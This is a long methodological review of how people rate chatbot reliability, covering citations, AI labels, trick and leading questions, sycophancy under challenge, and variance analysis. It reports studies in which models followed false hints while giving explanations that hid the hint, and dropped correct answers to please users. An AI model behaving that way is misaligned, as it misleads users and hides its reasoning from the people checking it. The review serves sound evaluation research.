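Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out to about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Contradictory explanations still scored 5.13 for justification, compared with 5.59 for consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which occurred on only three questions,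 so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

Sources made people more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. All the sources were real and relevant, and many participants wrote that they had checked them, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful, but the result fits the idea that sources help mainly when people read them.

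### Citations that do not support the claim

In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, answers with irrelevant links scored slightly higher than answers without links, but not when people checked the links. Answers whose irrelevant links people had checked averaged 7.55 out of 10, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers without links. The people who checked may already have been suspicious. Surprisingly, checking an irrelevant link did not detectably lower their trust in later answers.

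*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied citations using about 12,000 votes from a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support.

They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that one answer beats another. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, a lead of one unit on the normalised scale in either kind of citation raises an answer's probability of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

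This is a correlation, and answers with more citations may have been better in ways the researchers did not measure. People also voted for the answer they preferred, which is not always the one they found more reliable. Still, the votes and Ding and colleagues' randomised experiment both suggest that a citation can raise an answer's rating even when it does not support the answer.

Ding and colleagues found no detectable difference between one citation and five, but Search Arena users tended to prefer answers with more citations. One possible reason is that Search Arena users saw two answers side by side, which makes a longer list easy to notice.

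### Human and AI labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short exchanges between a patient and an adviser. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some people that it came from a doctor, some that it came from an AI chatbot, and the rest that a doctor and AI had produced it together. Only the last label was accurate, because a doctor had edited drafts by ChatGPT.

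In the first of two studies, 1,050 participants rated advice labelled as coming from a doctor 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than advice labelled as coming from an AI. A randomly chosen person who saw the doctor label would therefore give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. Advice attributed to both an AI and a doctor did no better than the AI's alone, scoring 0.29 standard deviations below the doctor's. A second study, with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, had similar results, and participants were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label than advice with the doctor label.

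The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so they did not lower every rating. They also had no detectable effect on how many people saved a link to the supposed service. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports the related finding that 1,276 adults trusted a doctor less if the doctor used AI, even if only for administration.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 adults in the United States rate the credibility of health advice from 1 to 5. Advice attributed to a human nurse scored 3.53, compared with 3.21 for advice attributed to ChatGPT. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 people in Britain, which makes their estimate easier to generalise. A note that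 ChatGPT had written a news article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The same shift on every SHS item would lower the total by about four points out of 100.

However, Wang and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI labels had no significant effect on credibility or quality. *Know Your Author* (2026) also found no reliable difference between short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label. Its sample of about 250 participants in three groups was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Reis and colleagues found. Fiction also gives readers less reason to worry about accuracy.

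A label can matter less than the text itself. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took real questions from a medical forum, with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. They varied the stated author independently of the real one, and each participant rated one answer. These are the average trust ratings from 1 to 5:

| Real author | Label: doctor | Label: chatbot |
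|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |

Raters scored answers 0.36 points higher when they were labelled as a doctor's and 0.82 points higher when ChatGPT had written them, and neither effect depended on the other. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found the same pattern in ratings of advice, where scores differed by 0.31 points between labels and 0.59 points between actual authors. A study that labels every answer correctly cannot separate these effects. In Ruben and colleagues' data, such a study would compare a score of 3.12 for doctors' answers with 3.58 for ChatGPT's, and put ChatGPT's lead at 0.46 points instead of 0.82.

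Ruben and colleagues, however, analyzed only the 1,454 of their 2,484 recruits who passed several checks, including naming the stated author correctly. Of these, 978 had seen the doctor label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the groups were about equal at the start, far more people in the chatbot groups failed the checks, perhaps because they did not notice or believe the label. The people who remained may therefore differ between labels, which weakens the benefit of random assignment.

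Labels can also change how many errors people notice. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people judged the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma. These flawed comments averaged 2.40 out of 5 without a label and 2.53 with an AI label, but 3.35 when labeled as written by a human. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People who saw the human label, or a label saying a human wrote the comments with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

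This matters more for a study of reliability than a small shift in average trust does. If a human label makes errors harder to spot but doesn't affect ratings of sound answers, its effect on the average depends on how many answers are wrong. Compared with no label, it would raise the average by almost half a point if half of the comments had flaws, but by only 0.05 if 5% did, even though raters would be just as bad at spotting each flaw.

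### What raters expect

Researchers can also describe the same AI system in different ways. Landrum and colleagues told some participants that advice came from ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and others that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. Credibility ratings did not detectably differ (3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse). ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of specialist training. Each participant also saw only one description, so nobody was prompted to compare the two.

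Descriptions of a system's motives may have more effect. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT published an experiment in which people talked to a mental-health chatbot after hearing that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People who came to see the chatbot as caring also rated it as more trustworthy and effective. But the researchers could randomly assign only the description, and not everyone believed it, so other differences between people may partly explain the link between their beliefs and their ratings.

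Wang and colleagues first showed half of their participants a short text about AI that writes news articles. They expected this to make the AI label more damaging, but it reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Perhaps these participants already suspected that AI had written the article, so they learned less from the label.

The questions on the form can also shape expectations. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores from two groups of crowdworkers, one of which had first checked for specific errors. That group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. The researchers call this priming, meaning that the list of errors influenced what people considered when scoring overall quality.

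That is plausible, but the crowdworkers who had checked for errors gave both sets of marks, so one person's general impression could affect both, and this alone would raise the correlation. Checking did not move the average quality scores in a consistent direction. In the first experiment, it lowered the average for three of the five sources of text and changed which one came first. In the second, it raised the average for all five models.

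The same issue arises with the System Hallucination Scale, whose name and items repeatedly mention hallucination or false information. Raters who see the form before they talk to the model may look for errors they would otherwise miss. A researcher could test this by showing the form to a random half of the raters before the conversation and to the rest only afterwards.

### When style is useful information

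Style can indicate how reliable a claim is, so not every effect of style is a bias. Suppose a model's hedged claims are right 60% of the time and its other claims are right 95% of the time. A reader who trusts the hedged claims less is using the answer well. If researchers removed the hedges to make all answers sound alike, they would take away a useful warning and then wrongly fault readers for missing the errors.

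Hosking and colleagues, by contrast, instructed their models to sound unsure regardless of how well the models could handle the topic. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to a cautious tone, but not how they would respond to a model that hedges only when there is reason to doubt its answer.

Researchers can distinguish useful style from misleading style by measuring its effect on correct and wrong answers separately. For example, raters might give correct answers an average of 4.1 and wrong answers 3.2 with the model's hedges left in, but 4.3 and 3.9 with the hedges deleted. The hedges would then lower both scores but widen the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.9 points. A developer who looked only at the overall average would remove the hedges, even though they help people spot errors.

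The explanations in Kim and colleagues' study were almost useless by this test, because they raised the justification score nearly as much for wrong answers as for correct ones. Sources were more useful, adding 1.9 points for correct answers and 1.1 for wrong ones. The test requires knowing whether each answer is correct, and so does the work by Steyvers and colleagues on answer length and stated uncertainty.

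### Hiding the source

The simplest control is blinding, or hiding the source of each answer from the rater. Researchers should remove model names, logos and phrases such as "as an AI", and show all answers in the same font and layout. Lay raters may then find it hard to guess the source. In Shekar and colleagues' study, members of the public could not tell a model's medical answers from doctors'.

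Blinded raters still form beliefs about the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. Their guesses were no better than chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they thought an expert had written. This belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have attributed advice to an expert because they thought it was good. Asking raters to guess the source after scoring shows whether blinding worked, but not which of these happened.

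Blinding is also unsuitable for some questions. A hospital that will offer patients a chatbot under its own name needs to know how patients rate it under that name. It should show raters the label patients will see, and use a blinded group to measure how much the label affects the ratings.

### Matching the style

Researchers can put models' answers into a common style to compare their content rather than their writing. Kim and colleagues asked for one paragraph of no more than 180 words, and generated explanations for correct and wrong answers with the same kind of prompt. Miroyan and colleagues switched off citations when they compared a model with web search against the same model without it on a general chat site, so the links would not influence the votes.

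Editing finished answers gives more control than asking a model to write in a certain style. An editor can list the claims in each answer, rewrite it in a plain style, and have a second person confirm that every claim and every justified hedge is still there. A language model can do the rewriting, but someone must check that it has not corrected an error or introduced one.

Ideally, a study should collect ratings of both the original and the matched answers, with each rater seeing only one version of any answer. If model A leads model B by 0.3 points with the original answers but has no lead with the matched ones, style probably accounts for the difference. Users may still prefer model A, and a study of perceived reliability should report that, but the lead would not be evidence that model A is more accurate.

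### Randomising labels and order

Researchers who want to measure the effect of a label should assign it at random, independently of the real source, as Ruben and colleagues did. False labels deceive participants, so the study needs ethical approval, and researchers should tell participants the truth at the end. Researchers should also ask participants whether they remember the label, but keep those who do not in the main analysis, because excluding them could make the groups no longer comparable.

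Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one label or several. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The paper also cites evidence that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility. An unlabeled answer is therefore not a neutral baseline if other answers are labeled. Showing each person only one label avoids this problem, but mixed labels are more realistic for a website that shows both human and AI text.

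A mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one, so researchers should randomise the order of answers for this reason as well as to guard against fatigue. In side-by-side comparisons, they should also randomise which answer appears on the left. Nahar and colleagues showed each article with a sound comment to some participants and with a flawed one to others, so that differences between articles could not be mistaken for differences in logic.

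The rating form should place the overall rating before any list of specific errors. Researchers should give all raters the same instructions and publish the exact wording with the results.

### Reporting the effect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a framing effect of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 16 / *d*² people in each group, provided that each person contributes one score. Detecting the difference of 0.28 that Reis and colleagues found would take about 200 people per group. The SHS validation study had 193 participants in total, so splitting them between two labels would probably have revealed only differences of 0.4 or more.

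If the study is large enough, researchers should report the framing effect in the same units as the main result, with its margin of error. For example, if model A scores 64 on the SHS, model B scores 60, and a one-line AI label lowers either score by four points, readers can see that the label changes the score as much as switching models does. Readers also need to know whether the models rank in the same order under each label. If A leads under one label and B under the other, researchers should report both results, because an average would describe neither group of raters.

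## Deciding what the model is asked

The rules for what raters or researchers ask the model before the rating, called the prompt protocol, are as much a part of the measurement as the questionnaire.

The choice of question affects the score because it influences both how often the model makes a mistake and how likely the rater is to notice it. The figures below are invented and assume that raters never report a mistake where there is none.

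| Kind of question | Model's error rate | Rater's detection rate | Error rate the rater reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater already knows the answer | 4% | 75% | 3% |
| The rater needs the answer | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| The rater made up a trick question | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The model makes more than twice as many mistakes on questions the rater needs answered as on questions the rater could answer alone, but the rater reports fewer mistakes on the questions they need answered. Most people use a chatbot for the second kind of question, but many studies use the first or third.

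### Black ice

In the validation study of the System Hallucination Scale, Müller and colleagues randomly assigned each participant two of five chatbots. Participants talked to each chatbot for fifteen minutes and filled in the scale straight afterwards. In each conversation they had to ask at least three questions about things they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions, which the researchers called "Glatteis" (German for black ice). Each trick question contained a false premise, such as a person who does not exist or an impossible event, which a good answer would point out.

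Participants wrote all the questions themselves. The supervising experimenters showed them examples and helped when they got stuck, but did not dictate the wording. They also encouraged participants to ask for sources and to challenge suspicious answers.

One participant asked for the area of Austria, and another asked what Austrian forestry law says about protective forests. The trick prompts varied more. One was "The Earth is a cube", which is easy to correct. Another asked for a detailed account of the career of Dr. Alistair Finch, a "famous fictional chemist" from a novel, with three quotations from peer-reviewed articles criticising his work. This prompt is ambiguous because the participant had told the model that Finch was fictional. A model that made up a career for him might have been treating the request as fiction, though it should not have attributed quotations to real journals.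 Raters could reasonably disagree about such a reply.

Müller and colleagues had two reasons for this design. If participants had used the chatbots as they normally do, most would have had few complaints and nearly all the scores would have been near the top. Correlations between items are hard to estimate when the answers barely vary. Writing their own questions also let participants use what they knew. A beekeeper, for example, could catch a subtle error about bees that a general question would never have provoked.

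The extra variation also makes the questionnaire look more reliable, as the researchers acknowledge. In the earlier formula for alpha, with ten items and an error variance of 1, reducing the variance of raters' impressions from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers alpha from 0.80 to 0.67. The published alpha of 0.87 comes from a session designed to provoke errors, so ordinary use would probably give a lower one.

The scores also don't estimate how reliable people find chatbots in everyday use. Müller and colleagues describe the scores as a lower bound, and add that having a supervisor present may have made participants more critical. Ratings from everyday use would probably be higher, since people who set a trap are looking for the model to fail. But nobody collected such ratings for comparison, and a model that handles obvious traps well could be rated higher in these sessions than by someone who needs references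 in a narrow field.

### How the mix changes the score

The protocol set a minimum for each kind of question but did not fix the proportions. A simplified example shows how much they can matter. Suppose a model's trick questions earn an average of −0.2 on the SHS and its ordinary questions +0.6. If half the questions are tricks, the overall score is

0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20

If only one in ten is a trick, it is

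0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.52

On the 0–100 version of the scale, the same model's score rises from 60 to 76. It also moves from "moderate" to "high" perceived reliability on the SHS, where the "high" band starts at 0.50. The model reaches the "high" band when fewer than one in eight questions are trick questions.

The example is simplified, because raters fill in the SHS once for a whole conversation. They do not average their opinions of individual answers, and they may remember one outrageous fabrication longer than five correct replies.

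The mix of trick and ordinary questions can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model A scores 0.0 on trick questions and 0.5 on ordinary ones, while model B scores −0.4 and 0.7. With equal numbers of each, A leads 0.25 to 0.15. If one question in ten is a trick, B leads 0.59 to 0.45. Both results are correct, but a report that gave only one would mislead readers whose questions are mixed differently. Researchers can avoid this by having raters score each kind of question separately.

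Real questions contain false premises too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them have a false premise. At that share, the model in the first example would score 0.40. The people who wrote those questions presumably believed the premise, whereas the SHS participants had invented theirs. Someone who holds a mistaken belief has no reason to complain when the model goes along with it. They can't tell from the answer's fluency either, because the five models in that study answered the questions with false premises as fluently as the sound ones.

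### Not all traps are equal

Models are more likely to overlook a false premise that they can use. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment with school mathematics problems, each with one unsupported claim added. When the claim supplied a value that the models could use in a calculation, they flagged it 8 to 30 percentage points less often than a claim they could not use. A question such as "Ibuprofen lowers blood pressure by five points, so what will my reading of 140 fall to?" is therefore probably a harder test than one about an imaginary chemist. However, the researchers had not told the models to reject unsupported claims, and accepting what someone says for the sake of a calculation is often reasonable.

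Trap questions can also reveal differences between models that other questions miss. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. It invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 to 62 percentage points more than comparable models. It wrongly declined to answer only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so a panel that asked only answerable questions would have missed its main weakness.

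A model that objects to everything would get a perfect score in a study that uses only trick questions. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of requests for recommendations, avoids this by pairing each flawed request with a sound one that is otherwise the same. Across 400 such pairs, eleven models identified 49% of the false premises and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests, so they were not simply objecting to everything. The knowledge questions in the SHS study are a looser control, since a question about the area of Austria differs from one about Dr. Finch in many ways besides being answerable.

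### Leading questions

Raters can suggest an answer in the wording of a question without meaning to mislead the model. Someone who asks "Ibuprofen is fine with blood-pressure tablets, isn't it?" has shown that they expect a yes.

Afolabi and colleagues, who also compared physicians' ratings with lay people's, tested an extreme version of this. They gave three models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. They then repeated the questions with an added line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", which was true in one condition and false in the other.

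| | Claude 4.1 Opus | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 20% | 26% | 13% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 51% | 0% | 0% |

A wrong hint cut accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. The models also had to explain their choices, but two of them never mentioned the hint, so a reader would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. The keyword search used to find mentions could have missed subtle ones. Claude mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, but followed it just as often when it mentioned it as when it didn't.

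The hint was unusually forceful. It stated the answer as a fact in the same message as the instructions, so a model could reasonably have taken it for an answer key. A patient's hunch would probably have less influence. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist such hints better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an automated audit by the developer Anthropic in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But the audit covered unprompted praise, agreement and contrition, so it does not show how the model would respond to a wrong hint.

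For a rating study, the correct hints matter as much as the wrong ones. If raters stated their own belief in every question and were right 70% of the time, and the models responded as they did to the hints, about 76% of the answers would be correct, compared with 89% for neutral questions. Yet about 94% of the answers would agree with what the rater already thought. Raters would find less to object to, so perceived reliability could rise as actual reliability fell. Specialists' beliefs are usually right, so if they asked leading questions, the model would look almost perfect because they had supplied the answers.

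Researchers can ask raters to phrase questions neutrally, but real users sometimes include mistaken beliefs in their questions. A matched design can measure how those beliefs affect the answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) took questions based on real search queries and put each to the models with and without a user's mistaken belief. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The researchers counted changes from correct to incorrect and from correct to uncertain separately, because a change to uncertain loses the correct answer without repeating the user's error.

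### What real users leave out

Even a neutral question can lack facts the model needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters. They wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and had three doctors agree on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

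The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any other source they liked. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. The models also did the task alone, with the full text of each scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
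| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better at choosing a response than those who used other sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites, and they did worse at naming conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with 91–99% when they worked alone. Many participants then left that condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right.

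Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the model's answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

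The comparison is not entirely fair to the participants, who were only imagining the illness and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score would not show that. Accuracy on exam questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

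The researchers also could not reproduce the result by having a model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their performance on a scenario did not predict how well people would do on it.

A panel that rates answers to carefully written questions will therefore miss failures to ask for details the user left out. Suppose the researchers write, "I am 68, take ramipril and a diuretic, and have reduced kidney function. Can I take ibuprofen?" A model that gives the right warning deserves a good score for that answer. But the woman in the example mentioned only her "blood-pressure tablets", and the panel has not tested whether the model would ask which ones she takes or ask about her kidneys.

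### Small changes in wording

Prompts can also differ in wording while asking for the same thing. Researchers have often reported that rewording greatly affects accuracy, but Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this effect to the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of the instructions. On one science test, Gemma 2's score under a conventional automatic method ranged from 25% to 90% across versions. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation across versions fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point.

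People then checked 600 answers from each benchmark, twelve for each of 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same for all twelve versions, but on the hardest science benchmark, at least one version changed the verdict for nearly half the questions. Average scores don't show these changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The exact wording may therefore hardly matter in a study with hundreds of prompts, but a rater who asks six questions can't count on gains and losses to cancel out.

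More recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between protecting different things, found no statistically reliable change in four models' behaviour after rewording 262 prompts. In *AlienBench* (2026), Mistral Large 4's average novelty score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording of a request to imagine an alien creature. Each average came from only ten answers, and one rewording also changed the content by stating that the creature had "evolved". *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews tests with survey questions, which suggest that larger models are generally steadier but that none is immune to paraphrasing or reordering the options.

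This evidence suggests that changing the information in a prompt matters more than changing its phrasing, so researchers should look first for missing facts, false premises and hints. To find out whether wording matters in their own study, they can write three or four versions of each prompt and ask each one several times to separate the effect of wording from chance.

Instructions about length or format can also affect ratings. Afolabi and colleagues told all three models to be concise and leave out unnecessary details in the answers that their panels rated. They also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. ChatGPT's lead in the physicians' ratings of completeness may therefore be partly due to how each model applied the instruction to be concise.

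### Giving way is not the same as correcting

The SHS is unusual in covering the conversation as well as the answers, with two items on how the model responds to guidance. Müller and colleagues included them partly because a model may merely accommodate the user, and they wanted to measure responsiveness rather than assume it. But the items record the rater's own judgment, so a rater who wrongly corrects the model will mistake its agreement for improvement.

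Suppose a rater mistakenly disputes a correct answer. One model apologises and adopts the rater's version, and the rater gives it the top responsiveness score of +1. Another model politely explains why its first answer was right, and the unconvinced rater gives it −1. This difference gives the model that is now wrong a 20-point advantage on the 100-point total.

Whether challenges improve answers overall depends on how often they rescue wrong answers and how often they ruin right ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted the two separately. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, then

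change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

One model, Qwen3-4B, initially scored 66% on a general knowledge test. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of the right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, though the drop could be due to chance. A researcher who limited replies to 96 tokens would have missed most of the corrections.

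The formula implies that challenges help only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), so they are riskier with better models. If a model is right 95% of the time, corrects half its errors when challenged and abandons 5% of its right answers, challenging every answer lowers accuracy by about 2 points. Raters who challenge only the answers they suspect are wrong can do better, because fewer of those are right to begin with, but how much better depends on how accurate their suspicions are.

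An apology doesn't show whether the model changed its answer. OLMo 2, another of the models, opened 80% of its long replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. Raters who heard this polite phrase may have thought that the model had accepted their correction.

Raters often express doubt about an answer and also supply their own. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the effects of these separately, using small open models and short factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, 81 wrong answers remained wrong after a first request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. Stating a plausible wrong answer also made models abandon many correct answers.

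Lee's models corrected themselves far more often, probably because they had room to reason. They also chose from four options, so a model that abandoned a wrong answer had a fair chance of picking the right one. But Tran's result casts doubt on a common reason for a high responsiveness score. A rater who writes "No, it was 1848" and gets 1848 back may agree that prompting produced a more accurate answer, although the rater supplied the correction and would have got 1849 back just as easily by writing that instead.

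Models differ in how readily they change their answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answers when asked only "Are you sure?", while Llama 3.1 changed its answers most often. That measure counts any change as sycophancy, including a change from wrong to right, so a model that rarely changes its answers scores well. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an older test, SycEval, for a similar reason, because SycEval reports the two directions separately but counts both in its overall sycophancy rate. The strength of the challenge also matters. SycEval uses four levels, starting with plain contradiction and then adding a claim of expertise, an argument and an invented citation. Earlier work cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) shows that repeated pushback overturns more answers.

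A researcher who wants to measure correction should therefore script the challenges and apply them to answers already known to be right or wrong. Half the challenges could only express doubt, and half could offer a specific alternative, sometimes true and sometimes false. The report should give the share of wrong answers the model corrected and the share of right answers it abandoned, next to the raters' responsiveness scores. Readers will then be able to see whether raters reward a model for abandoning right answers.

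### Fixed, self-composed and logged prompts

Researchers can write the prompts themselves, let raters write them, or take them from records of real use. Each choice supports a different claim.

| Prompts | Claim they can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Raters find one model more reliable than another on these questions | The questions may be unlike those that users ask |
| Written by raters | People like these find the model this reliable when they question it in this way | Differences between raters are mixed up with differences between questions |
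| Logged from real use | Raters find the model this reliable on the questions that users of this service ask | Often nobody knows the right answer or what the user left unsaid |

A fixed list is best for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions and the researchers can establish the correct answers in advance. They should keep some of the questions unpublished, or developers may train models on them. Even with fixed prompts, a model's answers can change from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a test that put the same questions to Claude Opus 5 every day for a month. On five days in September 2026, the model's answers became markedly more neutral, and the share of policies it judged to have no lasting effect rose from at most 2.5% to between 8% and 14%, depending on the setting. Anthropic had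 announced no change, and the researchers never learned the cause. A team that tested one model or prompt version that week and another the next could have mistaken this temporary shift for a real difference between them, so it is safer to test all the conditions on the same days.

Letting raters write their own prompts makes the best use of their specialist knowledge and comes closer to natural conversation. But if one rater gives a model 40 and another gives it 80, the second may be more lenient or may have asked easier questions. The SHS study has this limitation, and it also pooled five chatbots. Giving some of the prompts to other raters, or putting them to other models, helps separate the two explanations.

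Only logged prompts show how often each sort of question comes up, at least among people who already use the service. But logs contain private details, and removing those details can make a question impossible to judge. Raters also don't know what the person who asked the question needed. Only the first message of a conversation can be reused safely with another model, because the user wrote the later ones in response to the original model's answers.

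A team might combine the three by taking the proportions from a log, writing fixed questions of each kind with known answers, and adding a short period in which raters ask what they like. If the log shows that 5% of questions contain a false premise, the scores of −0.2 and +0.6 from the earlier example give a weighted average of 0.56, and readers with a different mix of questions can calculate their own figure. The score from the free period should stay separate, because its mix of questions is unknown until someone has classified them.

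Müller and colleagues recommend describing the raters and how they prompted the model whenever an SHS score is reported. They have published their participants' prompts, but they don't give the versions of Gemini, Mistral or DeepSeek. Anyone repeating such a study should also record the exact model, the date, the settings and the full conversations. Readers need the conversations to check whether a model that seemed responsive had corrected an error or abandoned a right answer.

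## Separating the sources of variance

If one chatbot averages 64 on a rating instrument and another averages 60, people may really find the first more reliable. The gap could also come from a few strict raters or a run of awkward prompts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how much raters, prompts and chance each add to the spread in the scores.

### Generalizability theory

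In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out a method for separating sources of variance, called generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. In a rating study, the question is usually whether the models would keep their order with new raters and new prompts of the same kind.

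The simplest case is a crossed design, in which every rater judges every model on every prompt. The generalizability coefficient is then

G = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mr / nr + σ²mp / np + σ²e / (nr × np))

- σ²m is the variance between the models' long-run average scores, which is what the study is trying to measure.
- σ²mr is the variance that arises because raters favour different models.
- σ²mp is the variance that arises because some prompts suit one model and some suit another.
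- σ²e is everything left over, such as misread questions, tiredness and one rater's reaction to one particular answer.
- nr and np are the numbers of raters and prompts.

G runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in this study and their scores in a repeat with new raters and prompts.

For illustration, the variances on the SHS's scale from −1 to +1 might be σ²m = 0.02, σ²mr = 0.04, σ²mp = 0.03 and σ²e = 0.10. With ten raters and six prompts, the denominator of G is 0.02 + 0.004 + 0.005 + 0.0017, so G is 0.65.

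| Raters | Prompts | Ratings per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 0.80 |

Quadrupling the prompts raises G slightly more here than quadrupling the raters, and increasing both raises it most. With six prompts, G cannot exceed 0.80 however many raters take part, because the term for prompts stays at 0.005.

The formula leaves out raters' general strictness and prompts' general difficulty because they move every model's score equally in a crossed design. Strictness matters if each model has its own raters. If strictness had a variance of 0.05, giving each model a separate panel of ten raters would lower G from 0.65 to 0.56. Even in a crossed design, strictness and difficulty matter for claims about a score's level, such as "this model scores above 75".

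### Variance in published ratings

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' judgments of whether chatbots' medical answers met written criteria. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, so replacing a few strict physicians would have changed little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high where information was missing, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variance, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

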